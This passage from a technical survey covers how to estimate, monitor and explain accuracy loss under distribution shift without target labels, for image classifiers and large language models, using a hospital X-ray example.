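Suppose the model has a source error of 10%, and the critic contradicts it on 3% of source films and 21% of target films. The first two terms add up to 10% + (21% − 3%) = 28%. With 2,000 films from each hospital and δ = 1%, the last term is 7.6 points, so the target error is at most 35.6%. The hospital could then rely on an accuracy of at least 64.4% if the assumption about the critic is true.

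The critic's boundary must be straight, either in the space of hidden representations or in the space of logits, and the choice of space can change the limit on the error. After the harmless move along v in the earlier example, a critic that uses both u and v could tilt the model's boundary by 45 degrees. It would then disagree with the model on 18% of A's films and 46% of B's, which raises the limit to about 44%, although the true error is still 16%. A critic restricted to the logits could not do this, because they depend only on u, and the limit would stay near 16%. After the harmful move along u, the restricted critic could predict "no pneumonia" for every film and give a limit of 40%, above the true error of 26%.

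Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 collections of images with many kinds of shift. The table covers models trained without a method for making source and target look alike. The second column gives the share of cases in which true accuracy was at least as high as the estimate. The other columns are in points.

| Method | Estimate not too high | Average excess when too high | Estimation error |
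|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| DoC | 17% | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 29% | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 26% | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Critic on hidden representations | 100% | – | 28.1 |
| Critic on logits | 99% | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| Critic on logits, without the last term | 76% | 7.7 | 8.9 |

The confidence-based estimates of accuracy were too high in 71 to 90% of cases, whereas an unbiased estimate would be too high about half the time. The critic on logits almost never overestimated accuracy, but its estimates were about 15 points too low on average. A hospital that relied on it and tolerated a 5-point loss would often reject a model that works well. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to make the other estimators more cautious, using corrections fitted on other datasets. The corrected estimators fell somewhat short of the intended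 reliability on new datasets and had larger errors than the critic.

The limit may be too low if training stops at a weak critic. Rosenfeld and Garg found that several earlier loss functions for disagreement, including Detectron's, produced critics with a smaller discrepancy than their own loss did. When they checked the assumption afterwards using the labels, they could show with high probability that it held for more than half of the datasets, and they found none where the labels proved it false.

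The assumption is more likely to fail for models trained to make source and target representations indistinguishable. A critic with a large discrepancy Δ could be turned into a classifier that distinguishes source from target with an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. Training that prevents this therefore keeps every critic's discrepancy small, even if the model's predictions often differ from the true labels. For these models, the limit from the logits held in only 75% of cases. The limit can also fail under pure concept shift, which can raise the error while leaving every critic's discrepancy near zero.

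### Monitoring a stream of inputs

Detectron and D3M check one batch at a time, but a hospital receives films continuously. A method by Amoukou and colleagues monitors each film as it arrives. It extends earlier work by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which needs the true labels, and avoids that need by using a second model trained to predict the first one's errors.

Such an error estimator is usually inaccurate, so averaging its predictions can be misleading. Amoukou and colleagues use the estimator only to separate inputs with high error from the rest. They use labelled source data to choose a threshold that flags as many high-error inputs as possible while keeping false alarms below a set share of the flagged inputs, such as 20%.

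Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of films at hospital A. The error estimator flags 8% of A's films, made up of 6.4% that the model gets wrong and 1.6% that it gets right. At hospital B, the estimator flags 20% of films. If at most 1.6% of B's films are flagged by mistake, as at A, the model must be wrong on at least 18.4% of them. The method subtracts a margin for sampling error from this 18.4% and raises an alarm if the result exceeds A's error rate plus the tolerance and a second margin.

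The margin for B's films comes from a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that are all valid at once with a stated probability. The hospital can therefore check after every film without raising the chance of a false alarm. The margin starts wide and narrows as films arrive. A more sensitive version of the test, which Amoukou and colleagues used in their main experiments, compares the 18.4% with the 6.4% of A's films that were both flagged and wrong, rather than with all of A's errors.

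The guarantee on false alarms depends on mistaken flags not becoming more common. It could fail if a new scanner made easy films resemble those the model used to get wrong. If B then had 12% mistaken flags instead of 1.6%, the method would count the extra 10.4 percentage points as errors. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings, but a hospital would need labels to check its own case. Errors the estimator misses do not cause false alarms, but they reduce power.

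In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of faces was unreliable for men with blond hair, and photographs of such men were then made more common in the stream. Monitoring the share of photographs flagged as likely errors worked nearly as well as using the true errors. Monitoring the average predicted error detected the shift much later.

They also generated about 7,300 shifts in four tables of data, such as house prices and credit records, by bringing back groups of cases that they had mostly left out of training. Monitoring the flagged share detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error estimators explained only 10 to 26% of the variation in the true errors, so even a fairly poor estimator can be enough to detect harmful shifts when they involve groups that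 the model handles badly.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state and Puerto Rico on census data from 2014, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They applied each model to the other places over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 people after the shift began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error detected 1%. Some of the missed shifts may have been tiny, because any increase in error counted as harmful. Others may have been missed because of concept shift, which caused most of the large losses that Liu, Wang and colleagues found in similar data.

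## How well do these diagnostics work on large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by generating a continuation. Suppose hospital A uses an LLM to answer doctors' questions about patient records, and its staff have graded 1,000 of the answers. Hospital B wants to know how often the same model will be right about hospital B's records, without grading any answers. The methods for image classifiers rely on a source sample, a fixed list of classes, and the model's probabilities or activations. With an LLM, all three may be unavailable.

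### What to compare the new data with

Companies rarely publish the data they train LLMs on. Even if hospital B had that data, comparing it with B's records would reveal little. The training data is so broad that some of it probably resembles the records, whether or not the model can answer questions about them.

The 1,000 graded questions from A are a more practical source sample, but a divergence from them shows only that B's questions differ from A's. That makes the grades from A weaker evidence about B, though the model may still have learned a lot about B's kind of record during training. B could also use its own first month of questions as the reference. A test would then detect later changes, but nobody would know how accurate the model was in that first month.

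Free-text answers have no classes, so methods based on the spread of predictions over classes do not apply. Grading also takes effort because a right answer can have many wordings, and developers often use a second LLM as a judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model is right 80% of the time at A. Then 92% of the answers the judge accepts are right, as are 36% of those it rejects. At B, the judge accepts 60% of the answers. Applying A's 92% and 36% to them gives an accuracy of 70%. But if the judge still accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns against the first calculation, because the chance that an accepted or rejected answer is right changes with the model's accuracy. The second calculation is the label-shift correction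 again, and it fails if the judge makes errors at higher rates on B's records than on A's.

### Four sources of confidence

An LLM generates an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalizes long answers. For example, 20 tokens with a probability of 95% each make an answer with a probability of 36%. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities avoids this. An answer's probability also depends on its wording. If a model writes "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half, each answer has a probability of only 50%, although both mean the same thing. Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how widely the probability spreads over the groups.

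Many commercial services return only text. Their users can still ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but that number correlates weakly with the token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two for 30 models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of 0.135 across questions. Stated confidence often fell in a narrow, high range. Its calibration error was 29 points for models with instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, and 19 points for models without it.

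Instruction tuning can also make token probabilities less well calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a calibration error on the MMLU exam of 2.6 points for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 17.5 for the instruction-tuned version. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the figures were 1.2 and 28.6. A correction that needs no labels reduced the error of the tuned versions to 4.8 points for Qwen and 14.2 for LLaMA.

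Agreement among repeated samples also requires only text. The confidence in an answer is the share of samples that give it, but a model can repeat the same mistake. In an example from *Mind the Generation Process* (2025), a model answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight of ten samples and so gets a confidence of 80%. Agreement can still be a useful target for calibration because it needs no labels, and the method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) learns to predict it. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, the method's calibration error was 8 points, against 14 for token probabilities.

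Anyone with access to the model's activations can also train a classifier on them to predict whether an answer is right. Such a classifier, often called a probe, needs graded answers for training.

### From single answers to a dataset

As with image classifiers, average confidence can serve as an estimate of accuracy. If c_i is the confidence in answer i out of n, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the estimate is off by

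(1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i).

If each confidence is 20 points too high or too low, independently and at random, the average over 1,000 answers shifts by only about 0.6 points. But if every confidence is 8 points too high, the average is also 8 points too high, however many answers there are. A new dataset is likely to cause such shared errors because an unfamiliar record format, for example, affects many answers in the same way.

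Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, simulated recalibrating a model's confidence to match a probe's predictions on 2,000 unlabelled questions. They compared three probes whose predictions were equally inaccurate overall. Two of the probes made errors that cancelled out among answers with the same original confidence, so the recalibrated confidences were typically within 0.6 points of the best possible ones. The third probe was always 8 points off in the same direction, so the recalibrated confidences were too, and using more questions would not have reduced that error.

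More reliable confidence in single answers does not guarantee better estimates of accuracy on whole datasets. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B's confidence was better calibrated than that of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, but it was a poorer guide to which of seven multiple-choice tasks the model did best on. Accuracy estimates made by grading a sample of answers from each task improved for every model as the sample grew.

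### ACUTE

In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) train a probe on the activations an LLM produces while writing an answer. In the simplest version, they average the activations at one layer over all tokens of the answer and add the answer's token probability. A random forest of 500 decision trees learns from graded answers to predict whether an answer is right. Other versions combine compressed activations from all layers.

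ACUTE was tested on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on three tasks: MMLU, writing commands that call other software, and summarizing scientific papers in about 25 words. A summary counted as right if its overlap with a reference summary exceeded a threshold. The table compares ACUTE on late layers with raw and recalibrated token probabilities. Each cell gives the calibration error in points, then a utility score.

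| Confidence | MMLU | Software calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 17; 0.72 | 22; 0.53 | 15; 0.66 |
| Recalibrated token probability | 7; 0.79 | 2; 0.78 | 8; 0.77 |
| ACUTE, late layers | 7; 0.83 | 7; 0.87 | 8; 0.77 |

The utility score, which Subramani and colleagues call EURO, rewards trusting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, averaged over different levels of risk. A perfect estimator scores 1. They introduced it because calibration error alone can mislead. If a model is right half the time, an estimator that gives every answer 50% confidence has zero calibration error but can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its utility score is 0.75.

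That constant estimator would also predict a dataset's accuracy perfectly as long as the accuracy never changed, but it could never warn of a drop. On the first two tasks, ACUTE is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so its average confidence should fall if a new dataset contains more questions of a kind the model gets wrong. But the main experiments trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so they provide no evidence about unfamiliar ones. ACUTE does need few labels. With one model on the software task, most versions trained on 25 graded answers had higher utility than token probabilities recalibrated on 1,000.

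### What trained confidence learns

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested trained confidence on other datasets. They used ten fairly small open models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, made from a science exam, a medical exam and arithmetic problems. When the models were asked how likely they were to answer each question correctly, their replies were almost uncorrelated with accuracy (r = 0.04). Yax and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, together with a linear probe on its activations, to predict its own accuracy before answering, and the correlation rose to 0.73. Part of the gain may come from reading confidence from a probe instead of a written number.

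The 0.73 correlation is for new topics from the same dataset, such as ophthalmology questions for a model trained on other branches of medicine. It also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low on average, since adding 20 points to the confidence on every question would leave the correlation unchanged.

To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model's probability concentrates on one option:

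consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / log(number of options).

Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option, even a wrong one, and 0 if it picks at random. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was far too high on questions where the model reliably chose a wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, its correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

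This accuracy tracking did not carry over to other subjects. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Yax and colleagues also found that the farther a test question was from the 100 most similar training questions, the more the confidence resembled consistency (r = 0.49). On an unfamiliar dataset, trained confidence can therefore miss errors that the model makes consistently, just as an image classifier's confidence can.

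For LLMs, the questions used to train the confidence estimator could serve as the reference sample. If hospital B's questions are far from all of them, B has reason to distrust the confidence estimates, even though the LLM itself may answer the questions well. Yax and colleagues used this distance to explain their results but did not test it as a warning of failure.

A confidence score that needs no training can work better on a new dataset than a trained predictor. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Luong Nguyen (2026) trained a classifier on about 1,000 graded questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to predict from a question's text whether a model would answer it correctly. The classifier's AUC averaged 0.66 over three models on new MMLU-Pro questions but fell to 0.55, close to guessing, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. It had apparently learned which kinds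 of MMLU-Pro question are easy. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, had an AUC of 0.68 on MMLU-Pro and 0.78 on TriviaQA. The classifier used a numerical summary of the question rather than the LLM's activations, so the result does not apply directly to probes like ACUTE.

### Expected accuracy over repeated attempts

An LLM usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore define capability calibration. Its target is the expected accuracy μ(x), the probability that a newly generated answer to question x is right. If 70 of 100 attempts succeed, the confidence should be 70%. Ordinary calibration compares the confidence with a single answer, which is either right or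 wrong. The two are related by

average squared error for single answers = average squared error for μ + average of μ(1 − μ).

For the question with μ = 0.7, a confidence of 70% is exactly right, but its expected squared error for a single answer is still 0.21. The average of μ over a dataset is the model's expected accuracy on it, so a hospital can average these confidences as before. It can also compute them before the model generates any answers.

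Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to every question in seven datasets from Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 1.8 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 54.9 points on SimpleQA (hard factual questions). The model was right 94% of the time on GSM8K and 3% on SimpleQA. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so on GSM8K it would have estimated accuracy to within 1.8 points. On SimpleQA, these figures imply an average confidence above 50%.

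They also trained linear probes on each dataset's activations and applied them to the other datasets. The table gives the average squared error for gpt-oss-20b. Always answering 50% would give an error of at most 0.25.

| Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| SimpleQA | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
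| MMLU | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| *Model's true accuracy* | *65%* | *4%* | *96%* | *84%* |

The probe trained on GSM8K was badly overconfident on SimpleQA. Its error of 0.86 implies an average confidence above 80% on questions that the model got right 4% of the time. The probe trained on SimpleQA was underconfident on GSM8K, with an average confidence below 20%. Both probes may have failed because they were trained on data where the model was nearly always right (GSM8K) or nearly always wrong (SimpleQA). The probe trained on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 65%, did much better on the other three datasets. A probe trained on TriviaQA and GSM8K together had errors of 0.07 on SimpleQA and 0.08 on MMLU. For Qwen3-8B, however, the combined probe did worse on MMLU than a probe trained on either dataset alone.

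Unlabelled questions from the new dataset can improve a model's confidences somewhat. In their main test under shift, Dey and colleagues trained a probe on 500 labelled source questions, applied it to 500 unlabelled target questions, and fitted an increasing function from the model's own confidence to the probe's predictions. They tested two models with three billion parameters on harder questions, other tasks and other subjects. The squared error was 5 to 16% lower than with a function fitted to source labels. Using the probe's predictions directly worked better still in all six cases. In a separate test on harder mathematics problems, the recalibration helped one model overall but made its confidence worse on prealgebra, and it did not clearly help the other model. The method also passes on any error the probe makes across the whole dataset, so it could not correct a probe as wrong as the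 GSM8K probe was on SimpleQA.

### Consensus across models

Other models' confidence may predict whether a model will answer correctly better than its own confidence does. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each question in six benchmarks, and averaged the yes-or-no replies into a consensus. For one or two models per benchmark, they also repeated the question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as the model's own confidence. They compared how well the consensus and the model's own confidence predicted which questions that model would get right. The table gives the AUC for each.

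| Benchmark and model | Own confidence | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Olympiad mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific programming, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Legal reasoning, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |

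Consensus did better in six of the seven cases and equally well in the other. It needs no training, so it doesn't depend on a training dataset. But it mostly identifies questions that are easy or hard for every model. On general knowledge, the models' shared estimate of a question's difficulty correlated at 0.59 with its actual difficulty. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting left out the questions on which nearly all models agreed or nearly all succeeded or failed.

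The AUC also measures only the ranking of questions within a benchmark. Moran and Whiting did not use consensus to estimate accuracy on a new dataset, and such an estimate would be too high if all the models were wrongly confident about hospital B's records. Even on the same benchmark, average stated confidence poorly predicted which models were more accurate.

*Operadic consistency* (2026) estimates accuracy for whole datasets. It measures how consistent a model's answers are on multi-step reasoning questions, then fits a straight line from consistency to accuracy over 11 models. The line predicted a twelfth model's accuracy to within about 3 points on average. But fitting the line requires the other models' true accuracies on the same dataset, so this test doesn't cover Hospital B's case, where the model is familiar and the dataset is new.

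### Divergence between hidden states

In principle, hospital B could compare an LLM's activations on its own questions with those on A's. It would have to decide which activations to use, such as those at the last token of the question or the average over the answer's tokens. It would also need to use the same instructions as A, because rewording the prompt can change the activations on every question without affecting accuracy.

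There seems to be no published test of whether divergence between an LLM's hidden states on two datasets predicts, by itself, a loss of accuracy. MetaEvaluator converts distances between datasets into accuracy estimates, but only after training on thousands of labelled datasets. Other studies use similar mathematics to study made-up answers. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) applied a permutation test to genuine and made-up answers to the same prompt. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups averaged 1.02, compared with 0.34 after shuffling the labels, but the test requires knowing which answers are genuine. *CrossHallu* (2026) measured the distance between consecutive layers and found it a weak sign of made-up answers when used alone.

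The closest result for whole datasets comes from detectors of machine-written text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested whether detectors trained on ChatGPT's output lost more AUC on text from other LLMs when the embeddings of that text, which are numerical summaries, were further from those of ChatGPT's output. Across three measures of distance and two sets of comparisons, all six correlations between distance and AUC loss were negative, between −0.30 and −0.44, and only one was statistically significant. If anything, the detectors lost less on text further from their training data, so a warning based on these distances would have been misleading.

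## What can a warning say about the cause of the mismatch?

Most of the methods so far produce an accuracy estimate or an alarm, and neither tells an operator what has changed. Suppose hospital B could get one of these two warnings about its chest X-ray model:

- "The films differ from the source data, p less than 0.01."
- "Expect about 8 points less accuracy, mostly on portable-scanner images."

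The first warning shows staff only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause could be a software fault or the time of year. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue.

The second warning gives the size of the expected loss and the affected subgroup. A fuller warning would also include the changed features and the type of shift. Each piece of information helps with a different decision.

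| Content | Example | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | About 8 points | Whether to keep using the model |
| Affected subgroup | Portable-scanner films | Which films to send to a radiologist |
| Changed features | Lower contrast | What to check in the equipment or software |
| Type of shift | Covariate shift, not more pneumonia | Whether to adjust the images or the model's probabilities |

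Most methods for producing this information need no target labels, but many need labelled source data.

### From raw films to a sentence

The Mandoline method (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) can produce the second warning. It applies importance weighting to a few properties that the user chooses, instead of to whole images. The user defines these properties by writing slicing functions, short programs that each answer a yes-or-no question about an input. Here, one function checks whether the image file records a portable scanner.

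Suppose we have 2,000 labelled films from hospital A and 500 unlabelled films from hospital B. The slicing function sorts both sets by kind, and we use A's labels to measure the model's accuracy on each kind. Each kind's weight is its share of the films at B divided by its share at A.

| Films | Share at A | Accuracy at A | Share at B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 10% | 76% | 60% | 6 |
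| Fixed scanner | 90% | 92% | 40% | 0.44 |

The model's accuracy at A is 90.4%. Weighting its accuracy on portable-scanner films and other films by their shares at B gives an estimate of 0.6 × 76% + 0.4 × 92% = 82.4%, a loss of 8 points. Errors on portable-scanner films make up 14.4 of the 17.6 points of expected error. The operator could see this warning: "Expected accuracy is about 82% instead of 90%, because 60% of films come from portable scanners, up from 10%. About four in five errors will be on those films." Sampling error alone makes the loss uncertain by about 3 points either way.

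The word "because" matters, since "mostly on portable-scanner images" could also mean that the model has become worse on such images. The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on each kind of film as it was at A. If B's portable scanners were older and the model's accuracy on their films were only 66%, the true loss would be 14 points. Mandoline's error bound includes a term for relevant changes that the slices miss, such as this one. The method also assumes no concept shift.

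With the same samples, a rise in portable-scanner films from 10% to 15% would also give a p-value below 0.01, but the model's accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points.

Ten slicing functions would divide the films into 1,024 possible combinations, many of them empty. Mandoline therefore fits a formula for the weights instead of counting each combination:

w(x) ∝ exp(Σ δ_i g_i(x) + Σ δ_ij g_i(x) g_j(x)).

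Each g_i(x) is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the second sum covers only pairs of functions that the user considers related. The user can also state how often each function is wrong, and the method corrects for those errors.

In one test, a network that classified faces as male or female was right for 97.5% of sharp photographs and 91% of blurry ones. The share of blurry photographs rose from 1% to 30% in the new dataset. With one slice for blur, Mandoline's accuracy estimate was off by 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.53 for ordinary importance weighting. This was an easy case, because only blur had changed and every photograph was labelled as blurry or sharp.

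In a harder test, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the new data, the second sentence always reused words from the first, which was rare in the source data. Using three understandable slices, such as whether the words overlapped, left an error of 6.9 points in the estimate. Adding the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9, and adding the output of a source-target classifier reduced it to 0.6. That last slice has no plain meaning, so the best estimate did not give the clearest explanation of the mismatch. Chen, Goel and colleagues had also moved 1% of the labelled target data into the source, so the test was not fully label-free.

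A hospital may not know which slices to define. *Monitoring and Adapting ML Models on Mobile Devices* (2023) describes Nazar, a system that searches for them. Nazar takes the inputs that a drift detector has flagged and looks for attributes they share, such as snow. It drops an attribute if a higher-ranked one covers the same inputs. It can only find attributes that the devices record, so a hospital that doesn't store the scanner type would never get a warning about portable scanners.

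### Which features have changed

The simplest way to find changed features without ground-truth labels is to examine which ones a source-target classifier relies on. A common measure is a feature's Shapley value, the change in the classifier's output when that feature is added, averaged over all orders in which the features could be added. The result describes only the data, so it may include a feature that the pneumonia model ignores, such as B's name printed in the corner of every film.

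Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, include the model in the comparison. They compute Shapley values for the model's own predictions on held-out source data and on target data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the features contribute to the predictions in the same way in both datasets. Otherwise, the second classifier's coefficients show which contributions have changed. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature i is

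a_i · (x_i − μ_i),

where a_i is its coefficient and μ_i its mean. A feature that the model ignores has a coefficient of zero, so it cannot cause an alarm however much it changes.

The method can also detect changes in how features vary together. In one example, the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. KS tests on the features detected no change, but the same tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. On census data, a model trained in California to predict long commutes showed the largest explanation shift in Puerto Rico, and citizenship status contributed most to it. Mougan and colleagues limit their claims to tabular data and leave images as an open question.

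Explanation shift identifies which features matter, but not how they have changed. To describe the change, Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, use transport maps, which are rules for moving each source point so that the whole set resembles the target. Many maps can do this, so they look for one that moves points as little as possible and is simple enough for a person to understand. A k-sparse map changes at most k features. A k-cluster map divides the data into k groups and moves each group by a fixed amount. Both kinds of map can be found without labels or access to the model.

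To measure how much of the shift a map T accounts for, they use

PercentExplained = 1 − W²(T(source), target) / W²(source, target),

where W² is the average squared distance between points under the cheapest matching of the two sets. Suppose half of the films are from portable scanners, and these are 10 units brighter at B while the rest are unchanged. If the two groups are far apart in brightness, W² is 50. The map "all films are 5 units brighter" leaves every film 5 units off, so W² falls to 25 and the map explains 50% of the shift. A map with two clusters can explain all of it.

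Cluster maps can mislead about where two groups differ most. Kulinski and Inouye compared men with women in United States census data and found that women were about 20 percentage points less likely to earn more than $50,000. In one of four clusters, middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, nearly 100% of the men earned that much, compared with 38% of the women. They conclude that the gap is widest in this group. But income was one of the features that defined the clusters, so this may simply be a cluster of high-earning men. If fewer women earn that much, the method has to match some of these men with women who earn less.

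One method for images trains a network to redraw an image from one hospital as if it came from another. With microscope slides from five hospitals, comparing the original and redrawn images clearly showed that each hospital stained its tissue differently. Heatmaps from a classifier that recognized the hospital did not show this.

### Describing the difference in words

With pairs of images, people still have to work out what the difference is. VisDiff, by Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, produces a description instead. It uses three public models but needs no labels:

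1. BLIP-2 writes captions for 20 random images from each set.
2. GPT-4 reads the captions and proposes differences. The first two steps are repeated with new samples.
3. CLIP scores how well each proposed description fits every image in both sets. VisDiff ranks the descriptions by how well these scores separate the sets, and drops those with no significant difference.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on 150 pairs of image sets with known differences. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, VisDiff's top-ranked description scored 61% and the best of its top five scored 80%, counting partial matches as half. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) improved on most of VisDiff's results by first building a more detailed description of each set.

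These tests used ordinary photographs. For chest films, the captioning model would have to recognize, for example, the cables and tubes common in intensive care. Even from a correct description such as "more films with cables", the hospital could not tell whether the cables affect the model being checked.

### Which type of shift

Roschewitz and colleagues developed a procedure that distinguishes label shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two. It needs labelled source images but no target labels:

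1. Compare the model's outputs with KS tests, and compare image features from a separate network, trained without labels, with MMD. If neither differs, report no shift.
2. Estimate the class frequencies in the target from the model's outputs. Resample the source images to match them.
3. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ, report label shift.
4. If they still differ, compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both shifts. Otherwise, report covariate shift.

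The procedure needs both the output tests and the feature tests because each misses much of what the other detects. On chest X-rays, the output tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women. On average across the datasets, the feature tests detected fewer than half of the label shifts.

Roschewitz and colleagues created shifts of known type by resampling X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 500 target images, the procedure correctly identified 85% of label shifts. It identified 89% of scanner changes with the same number of images or, for mammograms, 250 exams of four images each. Mixtures were harder to identify, and even with 1,000 images it identified 85% of them.

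The type of shift matters because the remedies differ. If pneumonia has become more common, adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough. If the scanner has changed, the hospital may need to make the images look more like A's or train the model further. Adjusting the probabilities when the scanner has changed can make the model worse. But the procedure can't distinguish a new scanner from a change in the patients, and it can't report concept shift.

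*WATCH* (2025) distinguishes concept shift from covariate shift by running one monitor for the inputs and another for the model's performance. It attributes the problem to covariate shift if both raise an alarm, and to concept shift if only the performance monitor does. Diagnosing concept shift requires true labels for the new cases.

### Risk Advisor

*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) presents Risk Advisor, which divides the risk of failure among three sources rather than naming a type of shift. Risk Advisor trains ten groups of decision trees to predict whether a classifier will be wrong on an input. It needs the classifier's labelled training data and predictions, but no target labels.

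Let p_m be the probability of an error according to group m, p̄ the average over the groups, and H the entropy in bits. The three parts of the risk are:

- **Limits of the model:** p̄, the predicted probability of an error. The suggested remedy is a more capable type of model.
- **Variability in the data:** the average of H(p_m), which is high where the classes overlap. The remedy is to let the model abstain and pass the case to a person.
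- **Data shift:** H(p̄) minus the average of H(p_m), which is high where the groups disagree. The remedy is to collect more data of this kind and retrain.

Suppose there are only two groups. If both give an error probability of 50%, the variability part is 1 bit and the shift part is 0. If one gives 5% and the other 95%, p̄ is still 50%, but the variability part is 0.29 bits and the shift part is 0.71 bits.

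The first two parts overlap. Where the true labels are close to random, any classifier will often be wrong, so p̄ is high even though a more capable model would not help. The method also learns from errors on the training data, and a large network may make very few.

On artificial data, each part was high where Lahoti and colleagues had created the corresponding problem. On real data they tested only the shift part, because nobody knew which errors came from the other two sources. For models trained on white wine, the shift part distinguished red wine from white with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.91. For models trained on census records of men, it distinguished women from men with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.57, which is close to guessing.

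The suggested remedy for shift worked well in one medical example. A model trained on heart disease records from the United States had an accuracy of about 60% on records from other countries. Retraining it with the 20% of a reserve sample that had the highest shift scores raised this to about 90%. When records were chosen by the model's confidence instead, accuracy stayed near 70%, even with twice as many added records. The remedy requires labels for the added records.

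### Does the difference explain the failure?

The main objection to all these explanations is that describing how the data differ need not explain why the model fails. This applies even to explanation shift, which takes the model into account. In one of Mougan and colleagues' examples, a model adds two features, and the label is also their sum. The first feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, but in the new data these ranges are swapped. Both features' contributions change, but the model is as accurate as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses the same example to show that an explanation shift need not change the predictions.

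Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, add that it isn't enough to look for features that have changed and are important to the model, because the model may be robust to that particular change. For example, a model that relies on the brightness of the lungs may still work well if every film becomes slightly brighter.

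The feature that harms a model's performance can also appear unchanged. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, simulated a new variant of COVID-19 that mainly affected older people. The share of positive tests rose from 40% to 80% among older people and from 40% to 50% among younger people. The share of older people stayed the same while most other features changed, so comparing one feature at a time would have flagged most of the others but not age.

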